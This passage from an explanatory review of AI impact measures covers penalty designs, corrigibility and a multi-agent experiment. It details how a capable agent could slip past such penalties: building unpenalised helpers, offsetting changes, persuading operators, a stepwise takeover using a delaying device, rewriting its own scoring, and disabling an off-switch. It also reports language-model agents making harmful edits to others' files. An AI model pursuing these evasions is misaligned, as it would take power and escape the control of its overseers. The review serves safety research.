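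People can easily tell these two consequences apart because they are fine with one and horrified by the other, but a score that used this distinction would need to know what people value. Yudkowsky therefore looks for a distinction that doesn't depend on values. Most ways of painting a car pink lead to people noticing, and only a few lead to runaway machines, so perhaps the score should exempt only the *typical* consequences of a task.

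This requires a rule for counting "ways". If every possible design for replicating paint is a separate way, those designs could far outnumber the kinds of ordinary paint, and replication would be typical. Yudkowsky also gives a case in which typical isn't good enough. If an AI has to shut down a nuclear plant, people want it to err on the side of preventing any release of radioactivity, rather than release as much as an average shutdown would.

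A more modest option is to list the permitted effects. Yudkowsky thinks a task may have only a few further effects that people want to allow. For the cancer cure, the designer could permit people to feel healthier, the population to rise and the extra people to use resources, and the AI would minimise all other effects.

Leaving something off a list of permitted effects is less dangerous than leaving something off a list of prohibitions, because the AI is usually just less useful than it could have been. The AI can still do harm by suppressing a benefit nobody listed, and Filan's objection to spelling out a cure's benefits applies here too. The wording of each permission also matters, because "the population may rise" permits a rise from any cause, including an AI that stops people from getting contraception.

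### Leaving the message out of the comparison

Armstrong and Levinstein think designers can define the good effect they want much more reliably than the bad effects they fear, so they look for ways to allow the good effect.

The easiest is to exempt what the AI tells people. Suppose the AI's only official output is a message O. The designers install a backup that sends a random message if the AI never starts, so that there is some chance, however small, of the same message appearing without the AI. The coarse-graining score then becomes

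R = max over w of |P(V_w | X, O) − P(V_w | ¬X, O)|

As before, X means that the AI started, ¬X means that it didn't, and V_w is the list of values that the chosen variables take in world w. The only addition is O on both sides. The AI now compares the world in which it sent this message with a world in which the backup happened to send the same one.

If the message is a recipe for a drug, people make the drug in both worlds, so the patients' recoveries cancel out in the comparison. If the AI also copies itself onto another computer while it writes the recipe, the copy exists in only one of the worlds, and whatever it does counts as impact.

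The method's weakness is that the score ignores everything that follows from the message, so the AI can put anything in it, including a recipe that also does something else or an argument that persuades the reader to let the AI out. Armstrong and Levinstein are clear that the method only blocks other routes to harm and leaves all the danger in the output, where it may still be very great.

Long messages cause another difficulty. A random string of 20 letters matches a given one about once in 2 × 10²⁸ tries. If the AI thinks there is even a one-in-a-billion chance that an intruder has tampered with the backup, a sensible message is far more likely to come from an intruder than from luck. The comparison world would then contain an intruder, and some of the things an intruder might do would no longer count as differences.

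### A stock pick that could have been luck

Armstrong and Levinstein's next version replaces the random backup with something that can write sensibly, such as a less intelligent AI, a chatbot, a selection of messages from the internet or a person. A sensible message is then no longer evidence that the AI was on. But if the score again counts the message's content, the AI's safest course is to imitate the chatbot perfectly, which makes it no more useful than the chatbot.

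To get around this, they exempt a result instead of the message. Suppose the owners want stock market advice. The owners decide to make an announcement, A, that the AI's advice was good if their fortune has grown tenfold in a year. The score compares the world given X and A with the world given ¬X and A, so a world in which the AI's advice made them rich has to look like one in which a lucky message did.

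In the most precise version, there are 1,000 stocks. Either the AI recommends one or the backup picks one at random, and A is the announcement that the chosen stock outperformed all the others. Without the AI, the probability of A is 1/1,000. If the AI is right nine times out of ten, it makes the announcement 900 times as likely, and this increase adds nothing to its impact score. Armstrong and Levinstein call the AI a "probability pump" because it makes likely something that might have happened anyway.

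The AI is still penalized for winning by sabotage or deception. Suppose that, given a lucky pick, there is a 1% chance that half of the other companies collapse within the year. An AI that made its own pick come first by wrecking the competition would raise this to almost 100%, for an impact score of about 0.99. Faking the announcement would also raise the score, because the owners would be no richer, whereas in the comparison world they would be. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that it would be very dangerous to give the AI the *goal* of making A happen, since A is only loosely connected with what the owners want. They use A only to pick out successful worlds in which there was no AI to tamper with A.

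The method works only for successes that luck could plausibly produce. If the announcement were "ageing is cured", then in almost every world where a chatbot's message led to it, somebody would have made a mistake or committed fraud, and the AI would be comparing its work with those worlds. The owners therefore can't get better advice than the backup might conceivably have given them.

The formula also has a gap, because it compares only worlds in which the announcement is made. Suppose a plan picks the right stock 90% of the time with no other effects, but crashes the whole market the other 10% of the time, which prevents the announcement. The crash is left out of the comparison, so the plan's impact score is 0. A designer could close this gap by also comparing the worlds in which no announcement is made with each other.

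### Two AIs and an asteroid

Some tasks have effects too large to be mistaken for luck. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an asteroid heading for Earth and a laser that can deflect it. A single low-impact AI wouldn't aim the laser properly, because saving the Earth changes a great deal. They therefore split the job between two AIs, with Alice working out the horizontal coordinate and Bob the vertical one.

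Each AI cares only about worlds in which the other one is off. Alice is almost sure that Bob is on, but she plans entirely for the unlikely case that he is off. She wants to give the correct horizontal coordinate while having a low impact, and in that case she can do both, because without Bob's coordinate the laser will almost certainly miss. Bob reasons the same way about Alice.

Suppose each coordinate has 1,000 possible values and a random number replaces any AI that is off. The probability of hitting the asteroid is then as follows.

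| | Bob on | Bob off |
|---|---|---|
| Alice on | 1 | 0.001 |
| Alice off | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

Alice looks only at the right-hand column, where switching her on raises the probability of a hit by about 0.001. Bob looks only at the bottom row and finds the same. Each therefore calculates a tiny impact, but together they save the Earth. If Alice escaped and took over the world, that would happen whether or not Bob was on, so it would get a high impact score.

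This works only if neither AI can tell that the other is running. If Alice and Bob are robots that can walk around, Alice will sooner or later see Bob moving. She still has to plan as if he were off, so she needs a complicated explanation for what she sees. Armstrong and Levinstein say that behaviour is then likely to become undefined, and that the robots probably won't act like careful laser aimers.

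One proposed way to extend the scheme to robots is for each AI to work out general rules for keeping its impact low while the other is off, such as "don't take over the world", and build a simpler robot that follows those rules everywhere. But many rules that have the same low impact when the other AI is off have different effects when it is on. For example, the AI would rate the rule "if the other AI is off, nothing happens, and if it is on, a nuclear war starts" as perfectly low-impact.

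Armstrong and Levinstein know of no easy way to exclude artificial-looking rules like this one in general. They compare the problem to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" as, roughly, green if examined before some future date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so the evidence alone doesn't favour "green" over "grue".

### Neutral, safe and useful at once

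The alignment researcher Rohin Shah doubts that any impact score can be independent of human values, rule out every catastrophe, and still leave the AI able to do something useful. His argument has four premises.

1. A useful plan brings about a result that people want and that wouldn't have happened if the AI had done nothing.
2. Under some other set of values, the same result would be a catastrophe.
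3. A score that is independent of values can't take into account which set people hold, so it gives the result the same number either way.
4. A safe score gives every catastrophe a number high enough to rule it out.

The score therefore rules out the useful plan too. For example, one plan might exterminate the malaria parasite and another the honeybee. If the score counts species lost, both plans score the same, so a limit strict enough to save the honeybee also protects the parasite.

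The fourth premise is the most questionable, because the argument needs it to cover whatever would be catastrophic under *any* values, while designers only have to protect people with the values humans actually hold. A neutral score could do that if the things people dread shared some feature, besides being dreaded, that the things they ask for lacked.

Turner replies that they do, because plans that end in disaster tend to involve the AI gaining a great deal of power. Attainable utility preservation penalizes such gains without referring to bees or parasites. Turner describes the aim as getting an agent to achieve its goal without becoming more able to achieve it. He considers this idea simple and natural, but thinks there is a decent chance that no simple, airtight formula for it exists.

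Other researchers pointed out a gap in this reply. The penalty is meant to protect people's ability to achieve their goals, but it applies to the AI's ability to achieve its own. These goals must differ, because an AI that already had the right goal wouldn't need the penalty, so it's unclear why restraining the AI's ability should protect anyone else's. The best available answer is again based on power, since an AI that stays weak leaves people about as able to pursue their goals as before. Penalizing changes in what people can achieve looks more direct, but Turner rejects it because an AI under that penalty would never help anyone do anything.

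The reply preserves neutrality and usefulness by narrowing what "safe" means. Safety in this narrower sense may well include protection from takeovers, but not from an AI that wipes out the honeybee and ends up no more powerful than before.

Krakovna would instead give up neutrality. In her interview on AXRP (2021), she said that an impact measure with no information about human preferences would be quite difficult to build and might be impossible, but that she didn't think having one was so important. Preferences can enter through the measure's description of the world, the weights it puts on different options, or both. She also raised the worry that learning those preferences may be no easier than learning human values in general. She would prefer to use as little of this information as possible, and thinks an agent could learn some of it by observing how people have arranged their surroundings.

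Krakovna's position seems sounder for everyday harms. The pink cars example shows that a score must include some information about what people want in order to distinguish noticing from replicating, and rough information may be enough.

### Turner's list of reasons for pessimism

Oliver Habryka, who recommended a grant for Turner's work, wrote at the time that research on impact measures was very unlikely to make much concrete progress on the core problems of alignment. Turner asked other researchers why they might think so and spent five minutes writing down his own reasons. He included anything he agreed with or thought an intelligent critic could reasonably raise, so the list isn't a retraction.

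Several of his reasons concern usefulness. Getting low-impact agents to do anything worthwhile may be much harder than it looks. A clean measure of impact may exist only for very powerful agents, and a weaker agent may overlook large effects because it can't predict them. Even a complete solution might do little to teach an AI human values, and it isn't clear how such a solution would lead to a good and stable future.

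Other reasons concern the people using the measure. An impact penalty takes computing power and engineering time, and training takes longer if designers start with a very cautious agent and gradually make it less cautious. Competing companies therefore have an incentive to skip these precautions. If many groups know how to build powerful AI and none knows how to align it, the first group to set the penalty too low or drop it brings disaster on everyone.

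Turner also quoted a concern of Christiano's about wanted effects. Christiano would like AI systems to help people negotiate, enforce agreements on dangerous technology, improve institutions and design better AI. All of these are large changes. He expects disaster to come from AI making the world change faster and faster until people lose control of where it is going, not from an AI that was meant to have a small effect and had a large one. He asks in what sense that would involve more impact than the help people wanted.

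Christiano thinks low impact would suit a world in which people could build an AI that transforms everything, have all decided not to, and mainly fear doing so by accident, but he considers that situation unlikely. Turner answers that if each agent could change the world only slightly in any direction, change would be slower and no single agent's abilities would suddenly take people by surprise. This benefit comes from slowing all changes, including the wanted ones.

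### Learning which changes matter

If a score needs information about human values, designers have to decide whether to write that information down or train the AI to predict it. Two people argue about this in the comments under Yudkowsky's article on Arbital. The surviving comments are unsigned. The one defending an explicit definition must be by Yudkowsky, since the commenter offers to edit the article and Yudkowsky created it. The one defending learning is probably by Christiano because it fits his views, but nothing on the page confirms this.

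The advocate of learning says the article compares low impact to a straw man, an agent taught a list of everything to avoid. A more realistic agent would avoid any change that it predicted a person would call problematic if asked. If the agent was bad at predicting, it would suspect that many changes were problematic and act cautiously. It could also fall back on treating every big change as possibly important.

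He adds that learning has a much better record than working concepts out by hand, and that it fits the way engineers already build AI systems. An explicit measure would require big changes to those systems. He also doubts that "low impact" has a clean definition, and cites the difficulties described in Yudkowsky's article as evidence.

Yudkowsky replies that he never meant a fixed list, and that he worries about what happens when people have to check the agent's suspicions. He imagines ten checkers who can each do 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day without getting sloppy, for a total of 440. If the agent notices the catastrophic change but ranks it 1,000th among its concerns, nobody looks at it. The argument about big changes doesn't help. If 1,000 big changes each have a 1% chance of being important, the agent has no reason to rank one above another, and the checkers have only a 44%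 chance of reaching any given one that day.

Yudkowsky has two further reasons to want an explicit account. He expects people will have to build the first powerful systems with known algorithms and limited intelligence, so they can't assume the system will learn whatever it needs. And a trained system, unlike a definition that engineers can examine, may have learned an odd substitute for low impact, much as an image classifier can mistake certain patterns of static for an object.

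The advocate of learning also worries about new situations, especially the move from a weak agent with dumb plans to a smart one that chooses its plans partly to *look* low-impact. He agrees that which measure an agent would learn, and how far it would hold up, are worth studying. He suspects that the two of them might not disagree about the finished system.

Learning is ahead in practice, since nobody has produced the simple core that Yudkowsky hoped for. His point about checkers still applies, however the system gets its measure. He suggests that impact scores would still be useful even if separating good effects from bad ones does require human values, because the AI could list a plan's effects in order of size so that its operators don't miss a large one. The measure would have to rank the large effects first reliably, but the operators would decide which effects are welcome.

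### Agents that do each other favours

In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) show how a penalty on harm affects help when both come from the same kind of action. Their experiment used pairs of language-model agents working in small, artificial code repositories. Each agent had its own task and could edit only the files it owned. In every task, one agent (the requester) needed a change to a file owned by the other (the owner) and was supposed to get it from a reviewer.

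After two warm-up tasks, the reviewer stopped responding. The owner could then make the change itself, which the researchers call a *favour*. Nobody told the agents to help each other, and they had no shared reward. Other, absent teams also relied on some of the files. In a *trap* task, the obvious change broke an absent team's software, while a more careful one gave the requester the same benefit and harmed nobody. In one such task, the requester needed a page limit of 1,000, and the owner raised the limit for every team when a separate setting for the requester would have been enough.

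Normally the agents earned 10 points for each test that their own work passed. Under the harm penalty, everyone also lost 10 points for each test that failed for an absent team. The researchers compared this with two kinds of feedback that cost no points. One named the broken tests and the edited files responsible, and the other also identified the exact edit. Each condition had 200 trap tasks, in 20 runs of 10. (The counts in the table follow from the published percentages.)

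| Condition | Favours | Harmful favours | Safe favours | Requester succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 155 | 68 (43.9%) | 87 | 77.5% |
| Harm penalty | 141 | 34 (24.1%) | 107 | 70.5% |
| Feedback on files | 165 | 42 (25.5%) | 123 | 83.0% |
| Feedback on exact edits | 174 | 36 (20.7%) | 138 | 83.5% |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours, from 68 to 34. It also reduced favours overall, from 77.5% of tasks to 70.5%, and the requester's success rate fell by the same amount. The number of safe favours rose by 20, so safe favours replaced most of the harmful ones that the penalty removed. In one pair of matched tasks, the owner lengthened a product code for every team when there was no penalty, but with the penalty it added an optional length and left the old one as the default. In another pair, the penalty stopped a favour that was already safe. The owner said it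 had no objection to the change but never made it, and the requester kept asking the absent reviewer.

Much of the drop in harmful favours may have come from information about consequences rather than from the lost points themselves. Agents under the penalty also saw a running record of the points they had lost to broken tests, which the agents in the first row did not. Agents that received feedback on exact edits but no penalty did almost as few harmful favours and helped considerably more.

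The comparison used only one model, OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, and a drop of 14 favours across 20 runs could partly be chance. Even without a penalty, models differ a lot in how often their favours do harm. In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 did harm in at most 1.4% of its favours on trap tasks, and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 42.5% to 75.2%.

Choudhury and colleagues also tried telling agents not to make any change that their own task didn't need. Like a very large weight on impact, this stopped all favours, including harmful ones, but the requester failed every task. The best result came from keeping the reviewer available. In a smaller test of 100 tasks, the agents then did no favours, and the requester succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 54% when the reviewer stopped responding after the warm-up. The reviewer was a script that approved only harmless changes, which the researchers could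 identify because they had built the tasks.

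## How a capable planner could score well and still do harm

The language-model agents in that experiment did harm because they made the most obvious edit. A more capable planner might find a plan that does great harm but has an impact score close to that of doing nothing. The known examples of such plans come from thought experiments and small hand-drawn grids, not from trained agents. Each relies on a particular feature of the baseline or the deviation measure. A designer can usually block the plan by changing that feature, but the change tends to introduce another problem.

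### Holding the world still

Suppose an AI has to cure cancer, and its impact score is the amount of matter that ends up in a different place than if the AI had done nothing. The cure itself moves 5 units. Because weather is chaotic, the AI's work also shifts 1,000 units of air. Machines that steer the air back to the course it would have taken would displace only 10 units. The AI therefore has a strong reason to take control of the weather, since the cure scores 15 with the machines and 1,005 without them.

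Yudkowsky calls the motive for offsetting on this enormous scale a stasis incentive. In his most extreme example, an AI spreads across the galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies as close as possible to its baseline state. In another, the AI edits its programmers so that they do whatever they would have done if it had taken the null action.

The stepwise baseline removes the reason to move the air back, because air that has already moved becomes part of the next baseline. But the AI's next action disturbs the weather again. If each day's work adds 0.02 to the penalty, 1,000 days add 20. If building a weather-control system adds only 5 and prevents all later disturbance, an AI that adds up its future penalties will build one on the first day.

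A better repair is to count only changes the AI can predict. If it can't tell where the air will go whether or not it acts, the disturbance adds almost nothing to its impact score, and it gains little by controlling the weather. But this repair leaves out some harm that nobody can trace, and it works less well as the AI's forecasts improve. Measuring attainable utility should also help, because control of the weather is useful for many goals and would count as a large gain in power.

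### The backup AI

Armstrong noticed that a second AI can make the first one's measured impact disappear. Suppose A and B share a job, and each would do all of it if the other stopped. The table gives the distance between the resulting world and one in which neither AI worked.

| | B works | B does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A works | 10 | 10 |
| A does nothing | 10 | 0 |

Each AI expects the other to work. A compares the two numbers in the left-hand column, B compares the two in the top row, and neither finds a difference. Each AI therefore has an impact score of 0, although together they have changed the world by 10.

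Suppose the task value is 1 if both AIs work and 0.9 if only one does, and the weight is 0.2. While B is working, A's net score is 1 for working and 0.9 for doing nothing, so A works. Raising the weight wouldn't change this, because A's impact score is 0. If B were switched off, A's net score for working would be 0.9 minus an impact penalty of 2, or −1.1, so A would do nothing. A weight that stops either AI from working alone therefore doesn't stop the two from working together.

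The argument depends on each AI expecting the other to carry on regardless. If B would notice that A had stopped and recalculate its own score, it would find an impact of 10 and stop too. A's baseline would then be the untouched world, and A's score would return to 10. The failure is most likely when the backup has no impact penalty, which might be true of another company's AI.

Both inaction baselines have this fault. The starting-state baseline doesn't, but it gives the AI a reason to take the sushi off the belt. Armstrong and Levinstein would instead make each AI indifferent to what happens if the other is on. A then uses only the right-hand column, and its score is 10.

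This is also how Alice and Bob deflected an asteroid while each had a tiny impact score. The same indifference would hide a harmful effect that takes two AIs to produce. Suppose A and B each make half of a poison, and neither half is dangerous alone. An AI that ignores the other gives its own half a score of 0. If it took the other's work into account, it would score the poison correctly but miss its own impact in the backup case. Comparing with a world in which both AIs are off gives a score of 10 in both the poison case and the backup case, but then B's work counts against A, and A can lower its score by sabotaging B.

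An AI might also build its own backup. During the AI's first task, the backup adds little impact, because the two together do only what the AI would have done alone. When the second task arrives, the backup can take over, and both score their impact as zero. The designer could penalise the AI during the first task for the impact that the backup will make possible later. But Yudkowsky points out that an AI that minimises its impact across tasks has a reason to calm the weather in advance, or to influence which tasks it gets.

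### Influencing the operators

Suppose an AI's next job will be either watering a garden, with an impact of 0.1, or building a bridge, with an impact of 4. Each is worth 1 when finished. If impact is given a weight of 0.2, the garden has a net score of 0.98 and the bridge 0.2. If talking the operators out of the bridge has an impact of 0.5, doing so lowers the AI's score by 0.1, but switching to the garden raises it by 0.78. The ceiling on task value contributes to this problem by stopping an ambitious job from being worth much more than a trivial one.

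If the operators keep a list of permitted side effects, the AI also gains by persuading them to lengthen it. It may look for side effects they would permit by mistake. Yudkowsky says the AI would have to be built so that it doesn't prefer one list to another, but he doesn't say how.

One way to remove the incentive is to score each task alone, so that the AI gains nothing from an easier task tomorrow. But then the AI can again build a backup today without a penalty.

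Counting any influence on the operators as impact has a different drawback. Suppose an AI foresees a flood, and the town will build a barrier if the AI warns it. The warning changes whether the town survives, so it may have as high an impact score as causing a flood would, while silence scores 0. In a discussion of attainable utility, Turner said that a low-impact agent shouldn't be used to protect people from disasters and would be better used as a technical adviser. A critic answered that an agent under this penalty could warn people of a disaster only if the penalty would also let it cause one. Turner's restriction is reasonable, but operators would have to remember that the AI's silence doesn't mean they are safe.

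### Building a helper and then doing nothing

Attainable utility measures what the agent itself could achieve. In 2020, Armstrong described how an agent could keep this measurement steady while building a *subagent*, a helper that then does what the agent would be penalized for doing.

In *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*, a robot earns its task reward when any robot presses a blue button at the end of a long corridor. Alcoves along the corridor contain special squares, and any robot that reaches one can teleport from then on. To discourage this, the designer adds an auxiliary reward for standing on a red button that no robot can reach without teleporting.

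The robot starts two moves from the nearest special square. If each move multiplies a reward by 0.9 and teleporting counts as a move, its attainable utility for the red button is 0.9³, or 0.729. If the robot were one move closer, that utility would be 0.81. So far, a heavy enough penalty works as intended, and the robot zigzags down the corridor, always staying two moves from the nearest special square.

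But if parts are nearby, the robot can build a helper. It stays two moves from a special square while it works, so its attainable utility doesn't change. Then the robot takes the null action forever. The stepwise baseline compares each of the robot's actions with the null action, so its impact score stays at 0 whatever the helper does. The helper steps into an alcove and teleports to the blue button. This is worthwhile if walking would have taken at least three turns longer than building the helper.

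The helper can have the same goal as the robot, including the penalty, and still be almost unrestrained. The penalty refers to the robot's abilities, so the helper can gain power as long as the robot doesn't.

Inaction rollouts make the trick harder, because they forecast what happens after the helper starts moving. In Armstrong's version, the helper is programmed to preserve the robot's abilities as long as the robot follows the policy assumed in the forecast, and to act freely otherwise. If the forecast assumes inaction and the robot does nothing, the helper is never free to act as it likes. In that case, the stepwise baseline works much like a baseline of inaction that starts when the robot builds the helper.

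A robot can evade even a penalty that compares its plan with doing nothing from the start, by building a helper. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong uses a grid in which the red button is 8 moves from the robot. The short route to the blue button takes 9 moves but passes close to the red one. If the penalty counts gains in attainable utility and is heavy enough, the robot takes a 28-move detour and earns a discounted reward of only 0.9²⁸, or about 0.05. A helper can take the short route, for a reward of about 0.39 before counting the time needed to build it. The robot stays 8 moves from the red button, so its impact score is 0. If building carries no penalty, using a helper earns more than the detour whenever the helper takes fewer than 19 moves to build.

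This works only if the robot gives up control of the helper. If the helper obeyed orders, the robot could send it to the red button once the helper was one move away, and the robot's own attainable utility would rise to 0.9. The helper must also stay off the red button, or the robot could obtain that reward by waiting. So the penalty still prevents the helper from pressing the red button, but it no longer prevents the helper from being able to press it.

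Penalties on losses of attainable utility are harder to evade. If the robot gives its legs to an independent helper, it can no longer reach the red button, and its attainable utility falls. The robot avoids this loss if the helper obeys orders. If the penalty counts both gains and losses, the robot needs a helper that obeys just enough to keep its attainable utility constant. Armstrong compares this to keeping very little cash but holding a bank card.

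He summarises which penalties a helper can neutralise:

| What the penalty counts | Stepwise baseline | Inaction from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the world, whoever causes them | Yes | No |
| Losses in the agent's own abilities | Yes | No |
| Gains in the agent's own abilities | Yes | Mostly |

One repair is to count the helper's abilities along with the agent's, but this requires the designer to define a helper. Armstrong points out that the robot could get the same result by rolling a boulder past the red button, and it makes no sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn. A commenter considered dropping the comparison with doing nothing, but concluded that the agent would then have a reason to stop people from becoming too good at the auxiliary goals.

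Turner called the gap between an agent's measured and actual power the main open problem for impact measures. He later proposed using the agent's own task reward as the only auxiliary reward. A helper that greatly improved the agent's prospects at its task would then raise the agent's penalty. Critics replied that this version doesn't prevent ordinary side effects, since a robot can break a vase without becoming better or worse at its task. They also wanted evidence that such an agent would do the task modestly, instead of either doing nothing or taking over, depending on how heavily the designer weighted the penalty.

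### A takeover in harmless steps

An agent can also evade the penalty by making each step of a long plan look no worse than doing nothing. Suppose it could take control of its surroundings in 100 steps. Control would be worth 1 under an auxiliary reward, and each step of delay multiplies that value by 0.99. Under the stepwise baseline, each step of the plan is penalized as a gain, because it brings control one step closer than doing nothing would. The 100 penalties add up to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63.

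One objector to Turner's measure suggested that the agent could first build a device to watch it for the next 100 steps. If the agent hasn't taken the null action by the end, the device delays it by one step. Once the device is on, the agent can expect to gain control after 101 steps in either of two ways:

- If it carries on without a pause, the device delays it by one step.
- If it takes the null action now, it loses a step by pausing, and the device does nothing.

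The agent's attainable utility is therefore the same after the next step of its plan as after the null action. Every step scores 0, and the agent still ends up in control. Switching on the device scores about 0.004, and building it can also score low.

Using inaction from the start as the baseline would expose the plan, because an agent that had done nothing would be no closer to control. But this baseline would also bring back offsetting. Lindner and colleagues instead propose a rollout that forecasts what the agent will actually do next. They object that an inaction rollout lets an agent jump but assumes it won't prepare to land. If the baseline forecast still assumed inaction, their change would also reveal where the 100-step plan leads. However, the agent's policy depends on the penalty, which would then depend on a forecast of that policy.

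Turner's fix was to add a penalty of 1.01 to any step that doesn't advance the task more than doing nothing would. Task value is at most 1, so the penalty always outweighs it. The agent therefore wouldn't build the delaying device, but it also wouldn't take sensible precautions that don't advance the task, such as closing the front door on the way to the store. The rule works less well if a single action can be large, like "go to the store and buy food". Turner gave the example of an AI chauffeur that builds a self-driving car and starts it with one action. Starting the car does advance the task, so a looser version of the rule would allow it. A critic replied that a successor like this car would be harder to interrupt than the original AI.

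### Small impacts that add up

Armstrong and Levinstein warn that many low-impact AIs could have a large impact together. Suppose 1,000 AIs each take water from a river that runs dry if more than 600 do so. An AI that takes the other 999 into account finds that the river will be dry whatever it does, so its impact score is 0.

Armstrong and Levinstein say that making the AIs indifferent to one another can deal with this kind of problem, but it doesn't help with the river. An AI that ignores the others counts only a little water missing from a full river, so its score is still close to 0. They call indifference a patch for a particular problem and would prefer a proof that no other problems remain.

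A shared total, like the irreversibility budget for purchasing agents, works better because it limits the AIs' combined actions. But it covers only agents whose actions are counted toward that total.

Impacts can also accumulate when one AI acts repeatedly. Suppose pressing a button has a 50% chance of completing a task worth 1, and each press adds 0.1 to the weighted impact. The expected gain from the next press is 0.5, which exceeds the added impact of 0.1, so the AI keeps pressing however often it has failed. After 20 failures, its weighted impact is 2, twice what the task is worth.

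To solve this, Turner subtracts past penalties from the score of every plan except doing nothing. Pressing until the button works takes two presses on average, so the plan is worth 0.8 before past penalties. After eight failures, the past penalties add up to 0.8, and the AI stops. But the designer has to decide when to reset the total to zero. Turner resets it at the end of a long period, such as 100 years, after which the AI has its full allowance again. Until then, the accumulated penalties can also stop the AI from taking a useful precaution.

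### Changing how the score is computed

If an AI computes its own impact score, it may be able to lower the score by modifying itself. Suppose its present probability module gives a takeover an impact score of 0.87. A cruder module that predicts the same future whatever the AI does would give every plan a score of 0. Switching to the cruder module would itself score 0 if the score comes from whichever module is installed afterward. If the present module scores the switch instead, the score is high, because that module predicts that a takeover will follow.

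Armstrong and Levinstein consider the argument that an AI committed to low impact will make sure its future versions are too. They don't find this fully reassuring, because a sloppy definition of the impact penalty, R, could undermine it. If the designer defines R as the output of a particular box, for example, the AI can alter the box. They want the definition to specify the calculation itself. Even then, some of the estimating might happen elsewhere in the AI, where the definition doesn't cover it.

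The designer could require the AI to judge every plan with its original module, but then the AI could never correct that module's mistakes. The robot that misjudged the width of its box would keep underestimating the danger to the vase.

The penalty R is not an ordinary utility function, because it depends on the AI's estimates of what will happen instead of scoring outcomes directly. Armstrong and Levinstein argue that goals which aren't utility functions are unstable, because an agent that has one will try to change it if it can. Adding a stable task value to the unstable penalty still gives an unstable total. They left open what such a goal would become after the AI modified itself.

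An AI can also lower its score by limiting its own future actions. In Armstrong's grid, a robot that has made itself unable to turn while walking can take the short route past the red button. Its attainable utility for that button doesn't rise as it gets closer, because it can no longer turn towards it. The robot's plan didn't include turning, so the restriction doesn't hinder it. This works if the penalty counts only gains in attainable utility.

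A comment under *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, another of Armstrong's posts from 2020, points out that such tricks depend on what calculates the penalty. A program outside the robot could keep assuming that the robot can turn, which would keep the penalty in place. But the program would then be wrong if the robot's steering had really failed.

### Searching for the gap

Yudkowsky expects any imperfect measure to have this problem. When a penalty rules out the best plan, the next best may be a similar plan that exploits a flaw in the measure's definition of impact. A more capable AI can consider more plans, so it is more likely to find one that does this.

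Suppose there are a million possible plans, and the measure wrongly gives 100 destructive ones an impact score near 0. Each of these has a net score of 1, while the best acceptable plan has 0.8, so an AI will choose one of the 100 whenever it finds one. An AI that considers 100 plans at random has about a 1% chance of finding one. With the same measure, an AI that considers 100,000 plans has a chance of over 99.99%.

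Designers can fix the flaws they know about, and Armstrong and Levinstein think more analysis makes an unnoticed loophole less likely. But they add that designers stop patching a design "when we can no longer think of reasons it is unsafe", which may be before it is safe.

The best reply is that a flaw matters only if exploiting it scores better than the acceptable plans. In Armstrong's grid, the robot takes the detour if a helper would take more than 19 moves to build. If every destructive plan with a misleadingly low score had a task value below 0.8, the AI in the example would choose the acceptable plan however long it searched. With many auxiliary rewards, a helper would also have to keep the agent's attainable utility steady for all of them at once. Armstrong thinks a capable agent could often manage this, and he notes that the helper only has to make the penalty lower than it would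 be for doing the job directly, not reduce it to 0.

A partial measure can still rule out many obvious destructive plans, such as driving straight through a vase. That makes it useful for weaker systems, whose accidents seldom come from searching for loopholes. If a planner can search much more widely than its designers, they would need some assurance that every way around the measure scores worse than an acceptable plan, including ways they haven't thought of.

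## What low impact adds to corrigibility

A low-impact AI needs corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction and shutdown, because operators who find a loophole in its impact measure can close it only if the AI lets them. A corrigible AI also needs to be low-impact, because correction does little good once a mistake has done lasting damage. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database might well have obeyed an order to stop, but the deletion took nine seconds and nobody had time to give one.

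Suppose an AI starts doing 3 units of damage a minute, its operators need 10 minutes to notice and stop it, and a third of the damage is beyond repair. The lasting loss is 3 × 10 × 1/3, or 10 units, even if the AI obeys at once. Corrigibility keeps the 10 minutes from getting longer. An impact penalty favours plans that do less damage each minute or leave less of it beyond repair. An AI that accepts correction should therefore also keep its plans small, at least until someone has had time to check them.

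Low impact may also limit the harm from mistakes that nobody corrects. *Towards a New Impact Measure* suggests that with a safe impact measure, even a very intelligent AI with the wrong goal might do small bad things instead of big ones.

### Why neither property guarantees the other

The usual definition of corrigibility doesn't limit how much an agent may change the world while pursuing its goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) restates the definition by Soares and colleagues as five criteria: the agent shuts down when asked, doesn't prevent its shutdown, doesn't cause its shutdown, builds only helpers that also respect shutdown commands, and otherwise pursues its normal goal. A demolition robot could meet all five and still demolish the wrong house if nobody noticed the wrong address in time to stop it.

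A garden robot that ignores every order to stop may still have little impact if all it does is water the roses. Resisting control can also be a small change. Cutting the wire to an off-switch moves only a few grams of copper, so an impact measure based on physical movement would hardly count it.

Besides shutting an agent down, people may want to correct it by changing its task reward. Turner argues in the same post that his penalty gives an agent no reason to favour or oppose such changes. But the task reward itself may give the agent a reason to oppose them, since an agent with a new goal will probably do less for the old one, and a neutral penalty would not remove that reason.

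### Disabling the off-switch

Krakovna and colleagues tested whether impact penalties make an agent protect its off-switch or disable it. They used a grid designed by Turner and colleagues, in which the agent is shut down before it reaches its goal unless it disables the switch.

| Deviation measure | Starting-state baseline | Inaction from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Left the switch alone | Left the switch alone |
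| Relative reachability, losses only | Left the switch alone | Disabled it |
| Relative reachability, all differences | Left the switch alone | Left the switch alone |
| Attainable utility, losses only | Left the switch alone | Disabled it |
| Attainable utility, all differences | Left the switch alone | Left the switch alone |

In the inaction baseline, the agent has been switched off. Suppose it can then earn nothing, but disabling the switch would let it earn 4 from one auxiliary reward and 6 from another. Disabling the switch raises both attainable utilities from 0, so a penalty that counts only losses is zero, and the agent can collect its task reward without a penalty. Counting gains as well as losses gives an average change of 5.

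The agent was still on in the starting-state baseline, so it must have left the off switch alone for a different reason. Krakovna and colleagues think it did so because disabling the switch is irreversible.

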